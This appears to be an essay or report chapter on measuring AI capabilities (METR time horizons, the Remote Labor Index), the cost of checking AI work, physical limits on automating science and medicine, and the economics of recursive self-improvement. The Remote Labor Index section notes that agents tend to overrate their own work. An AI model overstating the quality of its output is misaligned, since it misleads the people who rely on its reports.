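In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do most of the tasks and few of them were long. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) are eight hours or longer. Later models are too capable for these tests to measure well. METR labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and when METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 in June, it could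 not find an upper limit to what the model could do. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the fitted curve lower recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent, so the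 gap between the two may be smaller than it looks.

A tenfold increase in task length is also harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

The largest doubt is whether the tasks represent most jobs. The tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has fully written down. METR compares a time horizon to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in that time, since someone who already knows the project would be faster.

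AI models do much worse in AI companies' own work than general test scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts their 80 per cent horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that they complete 80 per cent of the time) at only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from general test scores for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's agents can do much longer tasks at 50 per cent reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Some of the failures may be on tasks that nobody could have done, which would make the real horizons somewhat longer.

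### Compounding errors

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any error ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer, and how much a lower error rate helps.

| Errors per step that the agent doesn't repair | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
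|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A human bookkeeper who gets one entry in a hundred wrong can still close the year's accounts, because she looks for the error when the totals don't match. Similarly, an agent that makes an error in one step out of 100, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, moves from the first row of the table to the second. It can then do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, even though it makes errors just as often.

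When the agent checks its work also matters. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and the agent has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong but always recognises a mistake when it checks. If it checks after each step and repeats the ones that went wrong, it needs about 1,010 steps on average. If it can check only the final result and must start again after a failure, it needs about 23,000 complete attempts on average. Programmers can test each part of a program as they write it, but someone planning a new hospital may not learn that an early assumption was wrong until the building opens.

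METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al.) said that AI systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in long workflows.

But compounding slips explain only some of the failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused all the failures, repeating a task would usually give mixed results. Some tasks evidently required something the model couldn't do, so more care or more attempts wouldn't have helped.

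### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that clients have paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, says the projects were worth more than $144,000 in total and that half of them took a professional over 11.5 hours.

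An agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide, without giving partial credit, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

The best agent succeeded at 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, and in November Anthropic announced 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the rise up to July came from a better setup. The Center gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The Center found the critic useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

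AI's success rate on these projects grew about sixteenfold in 13 months, even though no program can score them reliably. This is good evidence that AI's progress isn't confined to work a computer can score. Either skills from checkable tasks carry over, or developers have found substitutes for automatic scoring that work well enough, or both.

Most projects still fail, and the July results give some idea why. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center displayed Fable 5's work on the ring, an animated advertisement and a floor plan, and judged that a client would have rejected all three. Models also could not transcribe music or try out a fast-moving video game, though both can be quick jobs for a skilled person.

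Success was no lower on freelance projects that take people longer, and may have been slightly higher. Time horizons therefore describe programming much better than they describe freelance work in general, where the kind of task matters more than its length.

Epoch AI has run a similar test using its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65 per cent on average in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two strongest available, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements can still save time, but someone has to check which requirements it misses.

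### Checking as human work

Whether AI saves a person time depends on how long its work takes to check and how often it is right. Suppose someone needs *w* hours to do a task and *c* hours to check an AI's version. Suppose also that the AI is right with probability *q*, the check catches every error, and the person redoes whatever fails. The person then spends *c* + (1 − *q*)*w* hours on average, which saves time only if *q* is greater than *c*/*w*.

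If checking a ten-hour task takes two hours, an AI that succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time is worth using. If checking takes eight hours, as with a market analysis that has to be mostly redone before it can be trusted, the AI has to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. With a proof checker, checking takes almost no time, so even a very low success rate is enough. Horizons at 80 per cent reliability are therefore more informative than those at 50 per cent when work is hard to check or an undetected mistake would be serious.

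Checking becomes the bottleneck when AI gets better at producing work but people still check all of it. By Amdahl's law, if checking takes up two hours of a ten-hour task, AI can make the task at most five times faster, even if it does the rest instantly and without mistakes. A team that could once write ten safety analyses a month and now receives a thousand must hire more checkers, let most of the analyses wait, or use some that nobody has read.

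People don't always have to check all of a computer's work. Lean checks the logic of a proof written in it, so a mathematician only has to confirm that the stated theorem is the conjecture people meant. If an agent has a good record and its occasional mistakes are easy to undo, people can reasonably check only one in 20 of its results.

AI can also take over more of the checking. If two independent AI checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors, only 1 per cent get past both. But two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors, so the second would probably add little. Agents from different developers may also miss the same errors, since they learn from much the same text.

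Checking results doesn't seem to require a human brain, except where a person's own opinion settles the matter, as when a client decides whether she likes her ring. The difficulty of checking is mainly a practical barrier, and it persists because people need reason to trust an AI checker before they stop checking themselves. They can compare its judgments with those of experts, as the Center for AI Safety did. But once the AI checker is better than the experts, a disagreement no longer shows which is wrong. People then have to wait for the outcome, such as whether a bridge stands or patients recover.

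## Experiments, machines and waiting time in the physical world

How much of the work computers can do is a separate question from how fast the work gets done. Waiting to see whether patients recover takes time, but it isn't work. If a robot puts a dish of bacteria in an incubator on Friday and a computer counts the colonies on Monday, people have done none of the work, even though the bacteria grew no faster than they would have for a technician.

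The physical world limits what computers can do alone in three ways that people often confuse. First, computers can't handle objects by themselves, so a person or a machine has to mix the chemicals, feed the mice and lay the cables. Second, physical processes can be slow, because cells divide and concrete sets at their own speed. Third, some facts don't follow from anything people already know, so somebody has to do an experiment to find them.

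Computers have no hands, which limits their share of the work because a person has to do each physical task until a machine can. Slow physical processes and the need for experiments mainly limit the pace. They affect the share only indirectly, since every experiment that reasoning can't replace adds a physical job for someone to do. A delay of decades would not refute the claim that computers could eventually do all the work, but it would matter a great deal to people who are ill now.

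### Designing proteins

Many drugs work by sticking to a particular protein in the body, and biologists already use specialised AI models to design small proteins that do this. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins too, by reasoning and writing code.

*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the experiments. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins. For one of them, the model proposed two ways a new protein might grip the target, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would fit. Specialised models turned the designs into sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, and chose which to test. Onava, a protein company, tested 322 designs in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9 per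 cent) bound their targets.

The original paper on RFdiffusion, one of the specialised models, reported a success rate of 19 per cent. The comparison is rough because some targets are much harder than others. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from a Japanese site, reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for one target and only one was for another.

The difference between the two success rates also matters less than it seems. If each design has a 10.9 per cent chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At 19 per cent, it would need to test 11 for the same chance. Laboratories can test many designs side by side, so the lower rate adds some expense but hardly any time.

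In a second experiment, the models started with six small antibodies that already worked and redesigned the three loops that each one uses to bind its target. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70 per cent) still bound. Changing part of a working antibody is evidently much easier than designing one from nothing.

OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7 per cent at building proteins around a required feature, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion, but a computer did the scoring. In its account of an earlier project, OpenAI wrote that such tests of protein models "are often of limited value" because it is unclear whether better scores lead to more useful proteins, so the company needed a laboratory to find out.

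In these experiments AI designed the proteins, but they still had to be made and measured at Onava. A protein that binds is also far from being a drug. As oaoage notes, researchers still have to find out whether it interacts only with its target, stays stable, has the intended effect and is safe.

### Automated laboratories

Robots have done some bench work for years. In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool described a wheeled robot that moved between ordinary laboratory instruments, looking for a mixture that would help light to split hydrogen from water. It did 688 experiments in eight days, using the results so far to choose each new batch, and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. The chemists set up the equipment and chose the question, the ingredients the robot could vary and the measure of success.

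In 2023, an automated laboratory in Berkeley used computers to choose recipes for inorganic materials, robots to mix and heat the powders, and software to interpret the X-ray measurements. The team reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials, partly because the software had mistaken known compounds for new ones. The physical work had gone well, but the software had interpreted the measurements poorly, a task computers have since become better at.

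Both laboratories were built for one kind of experiment. People still supplied materials, repaired machines and dealt with anything the engineers hadn't planned for. If a laboratory does the same test 10,000 times, these jobs take up a tiny part of the time spent on each test. But if it does a new kind of experiment every week, people may spend more time adapting the machines than they would have spent doing the experiments by hand. A robot that could use any equipment made for people would make much of this work unnecessary.

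### General-purpose robots

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A second model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the lines were running.

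A success rate of 96 per cent could leave people with very little work or a lot, depending on how easily they can correct the failures. If the rate applies to single brackets and the robot picks one a minute, it fails about once every 25 minutes. If a person can fix each failure in a minute, one worker could in theory look after about 25 robots, so people would do about 4 per cent of the hours. At 99.9 per cent, one worker could look after about 1,000. But if a misplaced bracket stops the whole line, the factory may prefer to keep people doing the job until the robots are much more reliable.

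Brackets are also rigid and easy to grip. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives results for other tasks, which vary widely.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

The improvement is fast, but a machine that misses the dustpan half the time is not reliable enough to do a cleaner's job. The tests covered more than 200 tasks, including moving liquids with a pipette, which is one of the most common jobs in a biology laboratory.

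There is little reason to think that any physical task is permanently beyond machines, since the human body does all of them on about 100 watts. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman argues that once AI matches the best human professionals, it will quickly solve the problem of controlling robots, and companies will rush to build billions of them. He calculates that the sunlight people could capture would power 10,000 human-sized robots for every person. But every robot needs its own motors, joints and sensors, while anyone with enough hardware can copy an AI model in minutes, so computers could take over most of the thinking years before machines do most of the physical work. Genewein and colleagues expect the ways AI can act on the world to matter greatly, but leave forecasts about robotics out of their report.

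### How long a medicine takes

Even if robots did all the physical work, developing a medicine would still take years because of the waiting. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published estimates of how long each stage typically takes, starting after researchers have chosen a protein to target. The table applies two sets of assumptions to their figures. In the "most generous" column, early research and the final review consist entirely of thinking, and AI makes all thinking instant. In the "more cautious" column, half of early research is laboratory work, and both that work and the final review take as long as before.

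| Stage | Usual time (years) | Instant thinking, most generous | Instant thinking, more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding compounds that act on the target | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Narrowing them down to a promising few | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Improving the best ones | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phase I trial (safety, in a few people) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
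| Phase II trial (first test of benefit) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Phase III trial (large test of benefit and safety) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Review by regulators, and launch | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **13.5** | **7.5** | **11.25** |

If computers did all the thinking instantly, medicines would therefore be developed between 1.2 and 1.8 times as fast, and patients would still wait more than half as long as before. Amdahl's law applies again, because tests and trials don't speed up.

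Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the sequence of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Even if AI had designed it in a second, that would have saved only two days out of more than eleven months.

The table describes a drug that succeeds, but most fail. Paul and colleagues estimated that 54 per cent of drugs pass Phase I, 34 per cent of those pass Phase II, and 70 per cent of those pass Phase III, so only about 13 per cent of the drugs that enter trials pass all three. A company that tested drugs for the same disease one at a time, starting a new one whenever the last failed, would spend an average of about 26 years on trials before one passed.

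Better thinking could save much more of this time. If AI chose drugs well enough to double the success rate in Phase II, the average would fall from 26 years to about 15, although no trial would be any shorter. Alternatively, the company could test eight drugs at once, which would give it about a 67 per cent chance that at least one passed within the 6.5 years that a full set of trials takes. This assumes that the drugs succeed or fail independently. If all eight rely on the same mistaken theory of the disease, they will probably all fail.

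### What could shorten trials

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers what AI could do for biology and medicine. He says clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to tell whether they do anything.

A more effective drug can be tested faster because the trial needs fewer patients. Suppose half of patients recover within a year without treatment, and a trial compares a drug with a placebo. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit and at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the drug raises recovery from 50 to 55 per cent, they need about 3,100 patients. If it raises recovery to 80 per cent, they need about 70. A trial that enrols 100 patients a month and follows each for a year would take about 43 months for the weaker drug and 13 for the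 stronger one.

Twelve of the 13 months are follow-up, which a stronger drug doesn't shorten. A small trial also misses rare harms. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people on the drug to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once, and this trial would have 35. A very effective drug could go on sale sooner, but people would then learn about some of its dangers from the first patients who bought it.

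Researchers can avoid a long follow-up by measuring an early sign of success, such as whether a tumour shrinks, rather than whether patients live longer. But a drug can improve the sign without improving health. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. A large trial found in 1989 that patients taking one of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo. Amodei thinks a reliable early sign may be the most important thing researchers lack for testing drugs against ageing, which happens over decades. AI might find one in medical records, but proving that it predicts longer life would take long studies.

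Trials can also be fast without a strong drug if enough hospitals take part. Britain's RECOVERY trial began in March 2020 and by June had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among Covid-19 patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. Thousands of patients had joined, and the trial measured survival after only 28 days. Doctors had used dexamethasone for decades, so they already knew its risks. AI may help find more cases like this. Genewein and colleagues mention systems in which groups of AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs and compete over which are best.

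None of this would shorten trials to days. Amodei thinks the first Covid-19 vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months, and a very good drug might take about a year from start to finish. A year is less than a tenth of the 13.5 years in the table, but most of the saving would come from better drugs and faster approval.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei asks what would limit a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he means millions of copies of an AI model, each smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that there are five limits. Different limits affect how much of the work computers do, how fast the work gets done, or which problems anyone can solve.

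| Limit | Amodei's example | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed | Pace |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Pace, until someone collects the data |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict the motion of three orbiting bodies far ahead in most cases | Which problems anyone can solve |
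| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Share, if the law reserves work for people, and otherwise pace |
| Physical laws | Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy | Which problems anyone can solve |

Complexity can make extra intelligence nearly useless for some tasks. Shulman tells 80,000 Hours that even an economy a trillion times as large might extend local weather forecasts by only a week or so. But he points out that an economy can also grow by duplicating what it already does, and unpredictable weather doesn't prevent that.

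Amodei's list doesn't include AI's lack of hands, because he assumes that AI would control laboratory robots "or simply" tell people which experiments to run, as a professor directs graduate students. In his scenario, people could still work full time in the laboratory while AI made every decision. His forecast is about pace, so it could come true without full automation.

He predicts that such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He reasons that a few discoveries, roughly one a year, drive much of the progress, and that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

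One of his main examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that scientists developed from a bacterial defence against viruses. He says that people knew about the bacterial system in the 1980s but took 25 years to see its use, and he concludes that a shortage of insight caused the delay. More insight might have saved some of those years, but for much of the time the data that would have prompted it did not exist. In 1987 researchers had noticed only some strange repeated stretches of DNA. Biologists proposed that these were part of a defence in 2005, after they had read enough viral genomes to find matching pieces, and an experiment with bacteria from yoghurt production confirmed the idea in 2007. The editing tool followed in 2012.

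### How far reasoning can replace experiments

Good reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed to solve a problem, but only up to a point. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 genes causes a disease, and that an experiment can switch off any group of genes and show whether the culprit is among them. A researcher who tests one gene at a time needs about 500 experiments on average. One who always tests half of the remaining candidates needs ten. Without other evidence about which genes are likely, no researcher, however clever, can reliably find the gene in fewer, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

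The ten experiments can instead all run in the same week if the researcher gives each gene its own ten-digit binary number, from 0000000000 to 1111111111. One experiment switches off every gene whose first digit is 1, another every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the responsible gene's number. This reasoning cuts 500 experiments to ten and 500 rounds of waiting to one. Real searches rarely go so well, because measurements are noisy, several genes may act together, and the right explanation may be one nobody has thought of.

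Simulation could replace some experiments, as it already does in much of engineering. In particle physics, it can't be used to decide between theories, because a simulation has to assume one of them. Biology lies in between, because its molecules obey laws that physicists know well, but calculating what every molecule in a body will do is far beyond any computer, and nobody could measure all their starting positions.

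AI can sometimes avoid that calculation by learning from past experiments. Finding a protein's structure used to take months or years in a laboratory, and AlphaFold now predicts many structures in minutes. It learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over half a century. Scientists have no comparable collection of complete records showing what thousands of different drugs did to each organ in the human body, so AlphaFold's success is weaker evidence than optimists think that other experiments will be just as replaceable.

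Amodei hopes that AI will develop cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict more accurately what will happen in people. Their accuracy for a new kind of drug would be uncertain until somebody had tried several such drugs in people, so the first drugs would still need full trials and later ones might need fewer. If simulations ever became good enough to replace human trials entirely, they would speed up the work and also let computers do more of it, because nobody would have to volunteer.

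## How AI could speed up its own improvement, and what could limit it

Many of the barriers to full automation are things AI can't yet do well, such as judging research ideas, finishing long tasks or controlling a robot's hands. AI researchers are working on all of these. If AI took over their work completely, it could keep getting better at these things, and then work on barriers that today's models can't overcome. Automating AI research could therefore lead to the automation of many other kinds of work.

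It would not remove every barrier. Cells would divide no faster, and a law that only doctors may prescribe drugs would still apply.

### The loop

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. It is the idea behind Good's "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues describe a version that works roughly like this:

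1. A company runs many copies of its best model as researchers, which write code, plan experiments and analyse the results.
2. The copies find better methods, such as a way to train models with less compute, or better problems to train them on.
3. The company uses these methods to build a model that is more capable, cheaper to run, or both.
4. The same chips can now run more researchers, or better ones, and the process starts again.

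This loop can be fast because it works by improving software. If the copies discover how to run a model with half the compute, the company can run twice as many AI researchers almost immediately.

Loops through hardware are much slower. AI already helps to design chips, but companies must then manufacture them and build data centres, which takes years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares how long different loops take. Improving a scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print circuits on chips takes decades. The fastest loops will probably stop producing gains soonest. For example, a model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold but never changes itself is unlikely to improve its performance very much.

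### How many researchers one company could run

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI research workforce could be. Language models produce text in short pieces called tokens, and OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion of them a day. On a test of AI research skills, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that equals one researcher's working day, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers.

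The number of tokens in a researcher's day could easily be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million researchers. It also assumes that a model as good as an expert would need about as much compute to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would stop serving customers and use all of its compute for research. But even a tenth of the lowest figure would be 200,000 researchers, and leading AI companies employ only thousands.

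The workforce could then grow without any new chips. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the same money would buy 100 times as many AI researchers in about eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But some of the fall in price came from better chips, so software improvements alone would take longer to produce the same growth.

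Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times as fast. Many would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments, and the best ideas might need better researchers rather than more of them.

### Returns to research effort

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling *A* halves the compute needed for a given result, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

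d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *L*^*a* × *A*^(1 − *b*)

The left side is how fast software improves, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* says how much extra researchers help. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly get in each other's way. The exponent *b* says how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

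growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^*a* / *A*^*b*

While people do the research, *L* depends on how many people companies hire. After full automation it depends on the software, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. So *L* = *k* × *A*, where *k* is another constant, and

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *k*^*a* × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

The returns to research effort, *r*, are *a*/*b*. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

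Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data. When the growth rate is steady, *L*^*a*/*A*^*b* is constant, so each doubling of research labour goes with *r* doublings of software quality. After full automation, each doubling of quality also doubles the labour. If *r* is above 1, the extra labour is more than enough to produce the next doubling at the same speed.

The table shows three cases in which the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

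| | *r* = 1.25 (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.8) | *r* = 1 (*a* = *b*) | *r* = 0.8 (*a* = 0.8, *b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

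If *r* stayed at 1.25, software would become infinitely efficient after 46 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. If *r* were 0.8, progress would slow, but software would still become about a thousand times as efficient in ten years. The value of *r* determines the pace of progress, but AI could do all the research in either case.

### Estimates of *r*

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three fields of AI by comparing the growth in published papers with the improvement in software. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the ranges were wide, such as 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards.

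They also measured effort by OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of staff from 2022 to 2025. Compute doubled about 1.9 times a year and staff about 1.2 times. Compute accounted for roughly two-thirds of research spending, so total effort doubled about 1.7 times a year. Software quality doubled about 1.6 times a year, which makes *r* about 0.96.

The table also includes an estimate by Tadepalli, and one for computer chess that Tadepalli quotes.

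| What the estimate compares | *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models: papers and training efficiency | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision: papers and training efficiency | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models: staff growth and efficiency, mainly in running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Language models: OpenAI's staff and compute, and training efficiency | 0.96 | Not given |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

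The data have several weaknesses. Paper counts leave out ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that most language models now use. Research effort probably grew more slowly outside the leading companies than inside them, so including it would raise *r*. But companies were also using far more compute every year, and some of the progress credited to better software may have come from that, in which case *r* would be lower. The average estimate of *a* was 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic but hope that the ratio *a*/*b* is more reliable than either number alone.

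Chan and colleagues calculated that, with the average of the three paper-based estimates, each doubling of software quality after full automation would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. With *r* at 0.96, progress would instead slow very gradually. The evidence is too weak to say which is more likely.

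AI does not do all the research yet, and the loop seems too weak to sustain itself for now. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports by Anthropic's engineers, who probably overestimate the benefit, imply about 9 per cent. The engineers' figure has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

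### Ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first and the rest are harder to catch. He reports that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace grew eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them.

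This is a good reason to expect *b* to be above zero, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. By this measure *r* was about five, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. The effort included equipment as well as people, so *r* for extra researchers alone would be lower.

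AI research has also used up some of its easiest gains. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data, which a company can do only once. Some methods are also close to a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's full speed can become at most twice as fast.

The total room for improvement may still be very large. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that after full automation, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limit. That much progress would take 6 to 16 years at the recent pace, or 7 to 19 months at ten times that pace.

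### Compute for experiments

The equation leaves out compute for experiments. Suppose a company has enough compute for ten large experiments a year. If it goes from a thousand researchers to a million, it will choose those experiments much more carefully, but it still can't run more than ten.

How much limited compute would slow AI's self-improvement depends on whether clever thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as compute got cheaper between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite answers from two models of research, one implying that thinking can replace experiments and the other that it can't.

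In one model, progress depends on total research compute. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58 in this model, which means that more thinking can easily make up for less compute. In the other, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its newest AI model. This brings the elasticity down to about zero, so a million extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments. Better software would not help either, because each experiment would still need the same fraction of the company's chips.

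Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to guess some of the most important numbers. For example, they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If the true proportion changed over time, the second model's result could be badly wrong.

Researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will perform from tests on very small ones, which saves a lot of compute. But one study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that training methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones, so small tests might miss many of the best ideas. The difference may also exist simply because companies were building large models and so found methods that suit them.

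In a case between these extremes, extra labour always helps, but less than extra labour and compute together. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates of *r* would then fall by two-thirds, to below 1.

AI progress could speed up a lot before a shortage of compute slowed it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which compute and labour are moderate complements. Under that formula, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers with no extra compute would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress would take 12 days.

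### Training runs that take months

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If a company spends nine months on research and three on training, making the research instant would let it produce four generations of models a year instead of one. To produce more than four, it would have to shorten the training.

The equation for *A* treats progress as continuous, so it can predict infinite growth in a finite time. Ord shows that this can't happen if each trip round the loop takes at least a fixed amount of time, because only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period and each can add only a finite amount. Infinite growth in a finite time would require the time per trip to shrink fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit.

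Ord thinks such shrinking is very unlikely. He expects progress to speed up as AI replaces slow human work, then settle into fast but steady growth once the time per trip can't fall any further, and level off as software approaches its limits.

Companies can avoid some long training runs by improving a finished model with further training, which is much quicker than starting again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms could keep shortening training runs and experiments. Seven doublings of efficiency would cut a 90-day run to about 17 hours. But the resulting model would be no better than the one that took 90 days, so the company has to choose whether to use each gain for speed or quality.

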